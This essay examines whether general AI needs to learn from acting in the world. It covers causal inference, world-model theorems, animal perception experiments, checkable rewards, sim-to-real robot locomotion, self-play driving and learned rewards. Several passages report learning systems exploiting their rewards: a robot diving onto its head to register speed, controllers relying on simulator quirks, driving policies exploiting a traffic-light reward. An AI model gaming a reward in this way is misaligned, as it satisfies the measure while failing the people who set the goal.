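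This is a strong argument about exceeding human knowledge but a weaker one about general intelligence, since Silver and Sutton grant that imitation is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. A defender could reply that people sometimes discover that their teachers were wrong, so a machine that can never do this lacks a human ability. That seems right, but the machine might need only the ability to run a test and revise its conclusions based on the result, rather than a lifetime of grounded rewards.

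Silver and Sutton also use the word "grounded" broadly. Their examples of grounded signals include exam results, profit, likes, heart rate, and the strength of a new material as measured in a simulator. They also describe a way for users' feedback to adjust which signals count. They want the reward to depend on what happens after the learner acts, but for some purposes they accept that this can happen in a simulation, so they are not arguing for training in the physical world.

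### Observation and intervention

There is also a mathematical reason to think watching is not enough. Suppose a learner has records of 2,000 drives, half of them in fog, and wants to know whether fog lights prevent near-misses. Drivers usually switch the lights on in fog and leave them off in clear weather.

| | Lights on | Lights off |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy drives | 900 drives, 90 near-misses (10%) | 100 drives, 20 near-misses (20%) |
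| Clear drives | 100 drives, 2 near-misses (2%) | 900 drives, 18 near-misses (2%) |
| All drives | 1,000 drives, 92 near-misses (9.2%) | 1,000 drives, 38 near-misses (3.8%) |

If the records leave out the weather, the learner sees only the bottom row. Drives with the lights on have more than twice as many near-misses, so the learner might conclude that fog lights are dangerous. That correlation would help it predict near-misses, because lights that are on are a sign of fog, but it would be a bad basis for deciding whether to switch them on.

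To find out what the lights do, we have to ask what would happen if someone set them without regard to the weather. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, writes this as *do*(on), to distinguish it from merely observing that the lights are on. Averaging over the two kinds of weather w gives:

$$P(\text{near-miss} \mid do(\text{on})) = \sum_w P(\text{near-miss} \mid \text{on}, w)\,P(w) = 0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.06$$

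The same calculation for lights off gives 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11. Switching the lights on therefore nearly halves the risk, although it appeared to more than double the risk in the records that left out the weather. A learner that flipped a coin before each drive to decide whether to use the lights would discover this without knowing anything about fog, because its choice would not depend on the weather.

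Acting alone would not be enough. If a driverless car switched on its lights whenever its cameras detected fog, its records would be as misleading as the human drivers' records, unless it also recorded what the cameras saw. A passive learner can also get the right answer by reading the top two rows separately, if somebody recorded the weather and the learner knows to take it into account. It could also read a road-safety manual. The example shows only that some records can't answer a causal question.

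### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Pearl has argued that a system which only optimises some property of observed data can learn only associations, whatever its objective, because it does not refer to the world outside the data. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) agree that a learner must intervene to discover an unfamiliar causal structure, but point out that it might learn *how* to intervene from records of past experiments. They compare this to a student who learns to be a scientist from a textbook about past experiments and then goes into the laboratory.

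Lampinen and colleagues' simplest test used five connected variables, A to E, whose connections changed from one episode to the next. An expert program changed each variable in turn, measured what happened to the others, and then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A neural network learned only by imitating records of the expert, in which D never affected E, even indirectly. The network then acted in new episodes where D strongly affected E.

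The network experimented, found the connection and exploited it, earning close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than simple rules did, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far. A harder version had ten variables, with a cue marking five as relevant. The network learned to experiment on only those five, even in combinations it had never seen. Follow-up tests confirmed that to succeed in the new episodes it had to intervene, not just observe.

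Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model that had learned only by predicting text. It had to change objects and observe the results to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of the same two features. When the third feature was the right answer, Chinchilla could discover this only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations can supply the link to the outside world that Pearl thought was missing.

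The internet is full of accounts of experiments, such as a programmer's description of changing one line at a time until a bug disappears. These accounts describe interventions even though the reader did not perform them. This is a good reply to the claim that a text-trained model can only repeat the causal facts it has read.

In these experiments, though, a handful of variables formed a network without loops, and the learner could see everything that the expert's choices depended on. Real records often leave some of this information out. A mechanic may replace a part because of a noise that no logbook mentions, and a learner that copies the logbook will learn the wrong rule. Lampinen and colleagues accept that learning by acting is often more effective and probably produces more robust strategies. Their result lowers the requirement to act but doesn't remove it, because someone must have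 acted in the past and the learner must be able to act when it meets something new.

### Why a capable agent must contain a model of its world

Sutton and Patel disagreed about whether language models have a model of the world. The question is difficult partly because people use "world model" for several things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. Sutton means a *transition model*, which predicts what will follow from each possible action. Othello-GPT's internal picture of the board represents the current state but not what each move would do to it, so it is not a full transition model.

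*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a transition model (the probabilities of what its actions will lead to), however it was trained. The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes. We let the agent choose between two ways to meet a goal. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in the next 50 pushes, or press a blue button and then have the door open more than k times. When k is 30, a competent agent will press blue, because the door will probably open about 35 times. When k is 40, it will press red. The agent switches at around k = 35, and 35/50 is the probability that a push opens the door. Since we can work out this probability from the agent's choices alone, its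 rule for choosing actions must contain it.

The same trick works for every action in every situation. Let n be the largest number of stages in the goals that the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate, so that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If p is the true probability that an action has a particular result, the estimate recovered from the agent's choices satisfies:

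$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the door, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. The error shrinks as n grows, so an agent that can carry out longer plans must have a more accurate model. This requirement does not apply to an agent whose goals are all achieved or missed immediately after its first action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's behaviour need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

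Rodney Brooks proposed that a robot can use the world as its own model. His office robots are compatible with the theorem because steering away from a nearby desk is close to the kind of immediate goal that requires no transition model. But a machine that had to pursue many long-term goals would have to learn how its world works. Richens and colleagues add that the goals in their proof involve only one agent, so social complexity may not be needed to explain abilities such as planning.

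The theorem specifies what an agent must know but not how it must learn it. Richens and colleagues trained agents on recordings of random actions, which the agents had not chosen, in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 possible actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but their choices still revealed a fairly accurate model of that world, and the model improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

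For language models, the dispute about what text prediction can produce therefore becomes a question about what the models can do. If a text-trained model could reliably achieve many long-term goals in some environment, it would have to contain a transition model of that environment, and Sutton would be wrong about that model. Success in a software environment would not show whether it also had a transition model of a different environment, such as a kitchen.

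The proof's assumptions are also far from real life. The environment must have a finite number of states, its rules must stay the same, and the agent must always be able to get from any state to any other, but some real changes, such as breaking a cup, can't be undone. The original theorem also assumed that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these two assumptions, although the model recovered from an agent that acts partly at random is less accurate. Neither result shows that the agent uses its model to plan.

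Richens and colleagues draw one conclusion that favours Sutton. Nobody can learn in advance an accurate model of everything an agent might meet, so they expect that a general agent will have to learn some things as it goes along. How fast it learns will then depend on how fast it can interact with its surroundings.

### The carried kittens

The best-known evidence that animals need to act in order to learn comes from an experiment Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. According to *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020), Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs on a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair could walk, and its movements pulled the other along, so both received equivalent visual stimulation. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a platform with an apparent drop on one side. The kittens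 that had walked could tell the drop from the shallow side, but the carried kittens showed no sign of doing so.

Held's group later gave each eye of the same kitten a different experience. The kitten saw through one eye while walking and through the other while being carried. It passed the test when using the first eye but failed when using the second. This rules out the idea that being carried had simply made the passive kittens afraid to move, since that fear would not depend on which eye the kitten used.

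Held found something similar in human adults. Participants looked at one of their hands through a prism that shifted the image sideways, and later tried to mark the corners of a square. They learned to correct for the shift only if they had moved the hand themselves, not if an experimenter had moved it. In another experiment, participants wearing prisms adapted if they walked about, but not if they steered themselves in wheelchairs. Held's team concluded that people had to practise the same kind of movement that needed correcting, since being in control was apparently not enough.

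Other researchers had trouble reproducing some of these results, particularly those of the kitten study. Some found that people adapted equally well whether or not they made the movements themselves. One team thought the carried kittens might just have paid less attention, so they gave some passive kittens toy cars to watch as they raced round a track, and let other kittens move their cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to recognise the drop without walking, while passive kittens that had seen as much light but had less reason to pay attention did not.

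This seriously weakens the original conclusion. It also makes the experiment a poor guide to machines, because a network that has to predict every frame of a video cannot ignore the video. But paying attention is itself something an animal does, and Bermejo and colleagues point out that the supposedly passive kittens could still move their heads or control the cart. They think activity comes in degrees, which may be why the experiments are hard to replicate.

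It is also unclear what the carried kittens had failed to learn. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* reports the objection that they may have seen exactly what the other kittens saw but had no chance to connect it to their own leg movements. If so, a system that learned by watching might understand a scene and still need practice to move through it. Similarly, the newly sighted patients in India could not at first match sight with touch.

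In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza provided human evidence against the view that learning requires acting on the world. According to one theory, we understand other people's movements by simulating them with our own motor system. If so, someone who has never had arms should struggle to interpret what other people do with theirs. Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested people born with missing or severely shortened arms and found that they could generally recognise and anticipate arm movements as well as other people.

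These participants had learned about reaching and grasping largely by watching, though they could also learn by moving their heads and bodies and interacting with other people. The study is good evidence that people can understand an action without having performed it, but it does not show that someone could learn to understand actions without ever having acted.

### Combining observation with action

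Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, think that a capable machine will need to learn both from observation, which they call System A, and from action, which they call System B. Learning from observation scales well to large datasets and can produce abstract concepts, but it is poor at distinguishing causes from correlations and includes no way of deciding what to learn next. Learning from action can find new solutions, but it often takes an enormous number of attempts and needs a well-specified reward.

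Babies seem to learn both by watching and by acting. At six months they can tell individual monkeys' faces apart as well as people's, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces, apparently through looking. Learning to walk is more like the learning Sutton describes. Babies roll, crawl, wobble and eventually walk, rather than beginning by copying how adults move. Children with hearing loss also babble, so the earliest speech sounds cannot all be imitations.

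The two systems can also help each other. A real body can move in too many ways for random trial to work, but observation can make the problem smaller. Dupoux and colleagues cite CURL, a program that learned compact descriptions of the screen in Atari games. A trial-and-error learner using these descriptions did as well as one that received the state of the game directly from programmers.

They propose adding a System M, a controller that would decide when to watch or act and what to pay attention to. Engineers currently make these decisions when they collect the data, choose the rewards and arrange the stages of training, and a deployed model learns "essentially *nothing*" by itself. Their paper presents a plan and doesn't report on a working system, so it can't show that System M would make a machine more general. But it restates Sutton's complaint in a way that doesn't require giving up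 imitation. On this account, language models have learned a great deal from observation but can't decide for themselves when to stop reading and try something.

### Whether a proof checker is part of the world

Developers already combine reading with trial and error by using *checkable rewards*, where a program checks whether an answer is right. DeepSeek-R1, for example, wrote several answers to the same problem during training, and a program compared each final result with the known solution or ran the code against tests. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones are 0.25 below. Training then makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

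Nobody has to show the model how to reason. Silver and Sutton quote DeepSeek's summary, "we simply provide it with the right incentives". But Patel's starting point still matters, because if all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. DeepSeek could use this method because the model had already been trained on enough mathematics to get some answers right.

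Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in a formal language, so a program can check every step. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by trial and error. It became the first program to achieve a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

A proof checker is an outside check because its result doesn't depend on what mathematicians think of the proof. That removes the ceiling Silver and Sutton were worried about, and they count AlphaProof's training as experience. But the checker applies rules that people wrote down, and it doesn't measure anything. Sutton told Patel that mathematics is different because it is "more like standard planning", whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

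Running code is a more mixed case. When a program runs out of memory, the crash exposes a limit of a real machine that perhaps nobody anticipated. For an agent that writes software, this is direct experience of the world it works in. But people usually write the tests, so the reward reflects what they thought to check. Software for a driverless car can pass every test in a terminal and still brake the car too late on ice.

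If proof checkers and code count as the real world, developers can meet the requirement for real-world training inside a data centre, and the requirement doesn't support Hotz's insistence on robots that learn outdoors. If they don't count, R1 and AlphaProof show that a system can become very good at mathematics without any signal from the physical world beyond what people put into its training data. The requirement would then apply only to abilities that no program can check, such as comforting a frightened child or carrying a tray through a crowd.

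Checkable rewards also arrive quickly. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent trying to reduce global warming could be rewarded based on measured carbon dioxide levels, but the effect of a single attempt might take years to show up in the measurements. Even if each physical experiment took only a day, one laboratory would need about 270,000 years to run as many experiments as AlphaProof made proofs.

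## Whether simulation can replace training in the physical world

A simulator removes most of the wait for physical results, because a computer can run thousands of simulated robots at once. George Hotz objects that a robot trained this way will later meet things nobody simulated, such as gravel, snow, a banana peel or a person trying to knock it over. Roboticists can test this objection by training a robot only in simulation and then taking it outside.

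### Why simulated skills fail on real robots

A simulator uses numbers supplied by programmers, such as the robot's mass, the floor's friction and the time a motor takes to respond, to calculate what happens when a foot hits the ground. Some of these numbers will be slightly wrong, and the simulator will leave out parts of the world altogether. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* that the robotics simulators of the time could not represent mud, snow or gushing water, because they were bad at modelling surfaces that give way or crumble.

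Small inaccuracies in a simulator can matter a great deal when a system learns by trial and error, because it adopts whatever behaviour earns a high reward, even behaviour that depends on those inaccuracies. *LoComposition* (2026) compares two controllers for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, one trained with a penalty for using energy and one trained without it. The controller trained without the penalty mastered harder terrain in simulation, but on the real robot it failed all five attempts at a course with steps and a downward ramp. When the researchers added a delay of 20 milliseconds to the simulated controls, this controller's error in speed rose from 0.17 to 0.47, while the other's rose only from 0.19 to 0.26. It had apparently come to rely on the robot responding instantly.

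### Training in many slightly different worlds

The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, which works as follows:

1. The designers list the physical properties they are unsure of, such as friction, weight, delays and sensor noise.
2. They choose a range of plausible values for each.
3. At the start of every simulated attempt, the program draws new values, so the robot may walk on something like ice in one attempt and rubber in the next.
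4. Training adjusts the policy to do well on average across all these worlds.
5. The designers copy the finished policy to the real robot without further training.

If ξ stands for one draw of the physical properties, and $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy π in a world with those properties, training looks for the policy with the highest value of:

$$E_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right]$$

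Suppose a long stride earns a robot 10 points on a dry floor but 0 on a wet one, where it falls, while a short stride earns 7 on both. A robot trained in a simulator with only dry floors will learn the long stride. If half the simulated floors are wet, the long stride averages 5 points and the short one 7, so the robot will learn the short stride. It could average 8.5 by taking long strides on dry floors and short ones on wet floors, but it would have to work out which floor it was on.

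Lee and colleagues' controller can do something like this. It has no cameras, but it receives the last two seconds of readings from the robot's joints and motion sensors. The researchers trained a separate network to estimate the ground's friction from the controller's internal state. When the real robot stepped onto a wet whiteboard, the estimate fell as soon as the first foot slipped, and it recovered about two seconds after the robot was back on normal ground. Randomisation can therefore teach a robot to adjust to the surface it is on, as well as to use one gait that is tolerable everywhere.

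### Snow that nobody simulated

Lee and colleagues trained this controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on simulated hills, steps and stairs, all of them rigid. The program varied the friction, added noise to the sensor readings and pushed the robot. Direct training on rough ground failed, so they split it into two stages. First, a "teacher" network learned to walk by trial and error in about 12 hours on a desktop computer. It received information that only a simulator can provide, such as the exact shape of the ground under each foot. A "student" network, which had only the readings available on the real robot, then spent about 4 hours learning to imitate the teacher. As the networks improved, the program kept choosing terrain that the robot could cross between 50% and 90% of the time.

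The finished controller let the robot walk through mud, moss, snow, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water without any adjustment. It never failed in the forest tests, whereas the robot often fell on loose branches or in mud when using an earlier hand-designed controller. It also controlled two robots through four one-hour missions in an underground robotics competition without a failure. In another test, the robot could still climb steps of up to 13.4 cm while carrying a 10 kg load, nearly a quarter of its total weight, even though no simulation had included such a load.

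This answers most of Hotz's list. The robot coped with snow and rubble, though neither was in the simulator. The wet whiteboard is a fair substitute for a banana peel. A shove is a weaker test of his objection because the simulator included pushes. The controller probably managed snow because a blind robot can detect it only when its legs sink, slip or meet resistance, and the simulated slippery hills and hidden steps had similar effects.

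The result depended on more than textbook physics, because the simulator included a model of joint control learned for each robot. The controller could only trot, and it would walk off a cliff if commanded to. Walking is also a favourable case for simulation, because a fairly short list of properties covers most of what can go wrong. Listing everything that varies when a robot opens a bag of crisps would be much harder. And balancing on four legs is easier than on two, so success with ANYmal does not guarantee success with the humanoid body that Hotz thinks a general machine would need.

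### Twenty minutes on the real robot

*A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022), the Berkeley experiment that Hotz cites, instead trained another four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, from scratch on the physical machine. A laptop updated the policy after every action. The reward was highest when the robot moved forward at roughly the target speed, with a small penalty for turning.

On flat ground covered in foam tiles, the robot mostly shuffled backwards at first. After 5 minutes it could inch forward, and after 10 it took large steps but could not keep its balance. By 15 minutes it had settled into a more careful walk. It used about 20,000 control steps, or 17 minutes of data, and the rest of the 20 minutes went to tasks such as getting up after falls. An earlier controller for the same type of robot needed 1.2 billion simulated steps, 60,000 times as many. However, a simulator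 can produce that many steps in a day, and the earlier controller worked on many surfaces.

| | Smith and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | About 20 minutes on the real robot for each surface | About 16 hours of computing, all in simulation |
| Surfaces in the real world | Foam tiles, a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn, a hiking trail | Moss, mud, snow, rubble, vegetation, running water, stairs |
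| Retraining for a new surface | Yes | No |
| Main failures and limits | Repeated falls while learning; people had to move the robot back into the training area | One gait; no way to see a cliff |

Hotz asked what happens when a robot meets something unexpected. Smith and colleagues trained the robot separately on each surface, so we can't tell from their results whether a robot that had learned on the lawn could walk straight onto the trail. A robot that needs 20 minutes of practice on fresh snow, with someone nearby to pick it up, copes with snow less well than ANYmal did.

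The A1, however, learned to move in ways that suited each surface without anyone having to model it. In mulch about a foot deep, it learned to kick up its front feet to dig itself through. Smith and colleagues argue that a robot trained only in simulation is limited to the strategies it learned there, while one that learns during use can keep improving. This matters most after lasting changes that the designers did not anticipate, such as a damaged leg.

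Training on the real robot also exposed mistakes by its designers. They first measured forward speed in the direction the robot faced, and it learned to dive onto its head, because a robot pitching forward moves quickly in that direction. They also changed the starting posture they had used in the simulator because it led to more failures on the real machine. But they still relied on simulation to choose the learning method and how strongly to damp the movement of the joints. In those tests, a simulated robot made no progress until they restricted how far each joint could move. The 20 minutes do not include any of this preparation.

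Learning on the device is therefore one way forward for walking, but not the only one. Writing as geohot, Hotz acknowledged that resetting a robot costs more in the real world than in a simulator, and that some bad states are much worse than others. A small robot can fall on foam tiles many times in an afternoon, but a car can't learn to avoid cliffs by repeatedly driving off them.

### Drivers that exist only in a computer

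Driving adds another difficulty, because other road users, unlike gravel, react to what the learner does. Hotz concluded that a machine must at some point do reinforcement learning "with other real agents". Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) tried to do without real agents in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. In their simulator, GIGAFLOW, a single neural network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world, so it learns by driving among copies of itself.

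Each agent earns rewards for reaching its destination and staying in its lane, and loses points for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration. The program randomly varies the weight of each reward and penalty for each agent, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few may drive against the traffic. An agent has access to its own weights but not to those of other agents, so it must learn to handle all these driving styles. Varying the drivers in this way serves the same purpose as varying friction in domain randomisation.

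The largest training run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the stated cost of under $5 per million km, that comes to less than $8,000. Complicated skills appeared only after long training. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of a highway into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed, but after 100 billion they all merged reliably.

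The trained policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, although its training used no recordings of human drivers. On one benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision and judged that their car could have avoided only five. In longer simulated drives, it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. Drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash.

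That comparison favors the policy, because every other vehicle in the long drives ran the same policy with its priorities set to safety. Two of the benchmarks began with recorded traffic, but formulas controlled how the other cars moved from then on, so no human drivers responded to the car in the tests. The policy also received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, instead of having to find them in camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that their work took place entirely in simulation and does not yet support claims about real roads.

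*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers wanted to drive. The policies got through intersections without collisions in specially constructed tests but did worse than GIGAFLOW on the standard benchmarks. They ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic lights and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. A policy trained only with copies of itself may learn to depend on other cars giving way, which other drivers in Tartu may not do.

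*SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It proposes rewarding the learner for driving in ways that are likely under a model of human driving. Even a little human data may help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps without human data collided in about 34% of one set of tests. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to about 24%. But three hours helped less than 30 minutes, and training on 50,000 maps with no human data reduced collisions to about 9%.

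These results suggest that a learner can acquire most of the mechanics of driving in traffic from artificial drivers, provided they are varied enough and respond to the learner's actions. It must learn local human conventions from another source, and recordings may be enough. That is much less than Hotz asked for, but nobody can be sure it is sufficient until such a policy has driven among people who have not agreed to drive predictably.

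### What Hotz's own company did

comma.ai has moved towards simulation for practical reasons. Goff and colleagues, including Hotz, call it "costly and impractical" to train a policy in the real world on the results of its own driving. This isn't quite a change of mind. Hotz's 2022 post described three stages for the company's software, which were hand-coded rules about lanes and cars, then supervised learning in simulation, and finally reinforcement learning in the world. He thought the last stage would work only with a decent policy to start from. Both the 2025 paper and *openpilot 0.11*, which completed a project that the company had begun in 2016, belong to the simulation stage.

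A simulator is useful here because recordings contain only the views that human drivers saw. If a policy trained on recordings drifts 20 cm towards the kerb, the view becomes slightly unfamiliar, so the policy makes a larger error and drifts further. In a simulator, the policy receives video of where its own steering leads and can learn to recover. The learned simulator generates this video, and it can produce a path back because it also receives images from later in the recorded drive. About 500 people used the resulting policies in their cars, for steering only. That is a much more realistic test than a benchmark, although a person was there to correct mistakes.

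The other drivers in comma.ai's recordings were real, but they were reacting to the person who made the recording. If the policy cuts in front of a van that the human driver had let pass, the recording doesn't show how the van's driver would respond, so the simulator has to predict it. In GIGAFLOW, the van would respond to the policy, but it would not drive as a person does. Neither method trains the policy among real drivers who react to it.

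### Robots that learn from the web

Walking and steering require little knowledge of objects, but a household robot told to "put the mug by the sink" has to recognise a mug it has never seen, find the sink and move its arm. For tasks like this, many researchers now use a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements.

One way to build such a model is to treat movement as another kind of text. If a gripper can be anywhere from 0 to 50 cm above a table, engineers can divide that range into 250 steps of 2 mm and give each step its own symbol. Once they do the same for the other directions and for how far the gripper is open, a few symbols can describe a movement. The engineers start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web. They then train it on recordings of people operating a robot by remote control,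 so that it learns to predict the next movement symbols as it would predict the next words. Many newer models output continuous movements instead, but they also begin with web training and finish with robot data.

Google DeepMind's RT-2 made this approach well known in 2023. It could follow some instructions about objects and categories that were not in its robot data, because it had learned about them from the web. Web data would more obviously help a robot recognise a mug than learn how tightly to hold one. RT-2 mostly recombined movements from its robot recordings, so it is better evidence that web training helps a robot decide what to do than that it helps with how to do it.

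Robotics researcher Eric Jang (2026, *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*) now thinks a model can learn to control a particular robot from a small amount of data about that robot, after learning most of what it needs from a broad mix of other data. He used to believe that a useful home robot would require millions of hours of recordings of people remotely controlling robots in customers' homes, similar to how Tesla collected driving data.

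The kind of data that helps has also become less like robot data. In 2023, researchers combined recordings from many different robots. By 2025, one company was using recordings of people working with hand-held grippers, and in 2026 Nvidia and others used *egocentric video*, which people film from their own point of view while they work. Jang estimates that robotics companies now train on roughly these amounts:

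| Data | Hours |
|---|---|
| Egocentric video | Millions |
| People using hand-held grippers | Hundreds of thousands |
| Remotely controlled robots | Tens of thousands |
| Careful demonstrations on the particular robot, for polished performances | A few |

By these estimates, there are about 1% as many hours of robot recordings as of egocentric video. But companies still need millions of hours of recorded physical activity, and tens of thousands of hours with robots is a lot. Most of the data now comes from people rather than robots, since people are cheaper to record. This is evidence against the view that a robot must learn mainly from the consequences of its own actions, but it hardly suggests that a robot can do without data from the physical world.

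Jang's evidence also comes largely from companies that sell or plan to sell robots. A controlled test would be to train two copies of a model on the same robot data, give only one of them the human video, and compare them on tasks that neither had seen. Jang expects the first general-purpose home robots to go on sale in October 2027. He thinks they may be able to fold laundry and put things away but will mainly interest enthusiasts.

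### Levine's warning about substitutes

Sergey Levine, a co-author of the 20-minute walking study, is more doubtful about substitutes for real robot data. In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, he compares simulation, human video and hand-held grippers to a spork, which is a poor spoon and a poor fork. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Substitute data resembles a robot's experience in some ways and differs from it in others.
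2. The data is useful only where a good solution is the same in both.
3. A more capable model is better at telling the two kinds of data apart, so it is more likely to learn separate behaviour for each.
4. Designers can hide the differences, but then the model also loses information it could have used.
5. So substitutes can add to real robot data but cannot replace it.

A weak model trained on video of a person holding a cup might detect only that something is gripping the cup, and apply what it learns to a robot. A stronger model may detect that the hand has five fingers and learn a grip that a two-fingered robot cannot use. Editing the hand out of the video would prevent this, but it would also hide how the fingers move when the cup starts to slip.

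Premise 3 is the most important and the least certain. A model that can distinguish a hand from a gripper need not treat them as unrelated. One of Levine's readers pointed out that language models can easily tell French from English, yet what they learn in one helps them in the other. The reader suggested that robots may need many more kinds of data, so that a model has to find what the kinds have in common instead of learning to tell two of them apart.

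Another reader objected that tennis players can become quite strong through drills before they face good opponents, so the useful question is how much real-world training a learner needs. Levine and Jang disagree less on this than they first appear to, since Jang would still finish training with data from the actual robot and Levine accepts substitutes as a supplement. Levine's view implies that adding human video to a fixed amount of robot data should help less as models become more capable, while Jang's suggests it should continue to help, and perhaps help more.

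Even when remote-controlled demonstrations come from the right robot, they teach it to solve problems as a person with a joystick would, including the hesitations, and they contain few of the mistakes the robot will make by itself. Practice exposes the robot to those mistakes. The A1's progress from shuffling to walking shows that a short period of practice can teach a physical skill. In another study, members of the same group combined simulation with physical practice, using about a million simulated steps followed by about an hour on the real robot. For Hotz's purposes, this is a sensible use of learning on the device, because the robot can start work without a huge amount of physical trial and error first.

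Even if all training took place in simulation, controllers would still need to be tested on real machines. The Go2 controller that mastered the harder simulated terrain was the one that failed on the real course, and five attempts were enough to show this. Choosing a controller by the simulator's ranking would have meant choosing the wrong one.

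## How a loss can be learned, and why it needs an outside check

A learned reward can mislead a learner, just as an inaccurate simulator can mislead an engineer. The case for competition relies on this risk. Its first three premises are that nobody can write down a complete reward for general behaviour, that the reward must therefore be learned, and that a learned reward needs an outside check. Engineers have built many systems that learn a reward or a loss, so we can compare these premises with the results.

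### Two levels of learning

In ordinary training, a programmer writes the loss and a learner changes its behaviour to reduce it. Learning the loss adds a second, slower process around the first. Let θ (theta) stand for the learner's behaviour, or more exactly for the numbers that determine it, such as the weights of a neural network. Let L be the loss, and let φ (phi) stand for the numbers that determine what the loss penalises. The inner learner looks for the behaviour with the lowest loss:

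$$\theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta; \phi)$$

The term "arg min" means the value of θ that makes L smallest, so θ*(φ) is the behaviour that the learner ends up with when its loss has the parameters φ. The outer process scores this behaviour with a separate measure, F, and looks for the parameters that lead to the highest score:

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi} F(\theta^*(\phi))$$

The same two lines describe a learned reward, since a reward is a loss with its sign flipped. Real systems only approximate these two lines, because the inner learner has limited time and the outer process can try only some values of φ.

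F has to be separate from L. If the outer process instead chose φ to minimise the loss itself, it could pick a loss that equals zero whatever the learner does, and every behaviour would count as perfect. This is a strong argument for premise 3, but it doesn't establish how good F has to be or how often the outer process must use it.

### A taste for sweet things

A creature might inherit the reward "eat sweet things". φ is the inherited setting that makes sweetness rewarding, and θ is the creature's habit of eating some items and leaving others. F measures the creature's health. A nourishing item adds 1 to F, a poisonous one subtracts 3, and the creature dies before it can reproduce if F falls below zero. It comes across ten sweet items, can't tell which are poisonous, and eats them all.

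| | World with 8 nourishing items | World with 5 nourishing items |
|---|---|---|
| Creature's own reward | 10 | 10 |
| Health, F | 8 × 1 − 2 × 3 = +2 | 5 × 1 − 5 × 3 = −10 |
| Result | It lives, and its offspring inherit the taste | It dies, and the taste dies with it |

The creature's own reward is the same in both worlds, and only F distinguishes them. If a fraction q of sweet items is nourishing, eating one changes the creature's health by q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3 on average, so a taste for sweetness improves its health only where q is above 0.75. The poison is the only outside check, and neither world contains a rival.

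### Rewards that evolved in simulation

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) simulated a richer version of this process to find out whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Each simulated creature inherited an evaluation network, a neural network that scored how good its situation was, and learned during its life to act in ways that raised the score. The check on the evaluation networks was whether the creatures survived and reproduced. Populations were more likely to last to the end of the simulation with both learning and evolution than with either alone.

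Nobody wrote a reward for these creatures, so the experiment shows that a reward can be learned when survival is the only check on it. But the programmers wrote the simulated world, so they decided what would kill a creature.

An evolved reward is useful because death is a rare signal. As *Learning and evolution* points out, an animal's senses give it information all its life, but this information only very indirectly indicates how well the animal is doing. Evolution may be able to turn some of this information into a signal the animal can learn from. For example, an animal that finds sweetness rewarding gets feedback with every bite.

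*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) treats the question more generally. It defines the best reward function as the one that leads a learner to the greatest fitness, the paper's version of F. This reward need not resemble fitness. For example, if fitness counts only food eaten, but a thirsty animal cannot eat, a reward for drinking would increase fitness even though drinking is not counted.

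They also proposed that evolution should settle on rewards that are right in most environments, while each individual should learn what leads to reward in its own. For example, a creature would inherit a taste for sweetness and learn which bushes have sweet berries.

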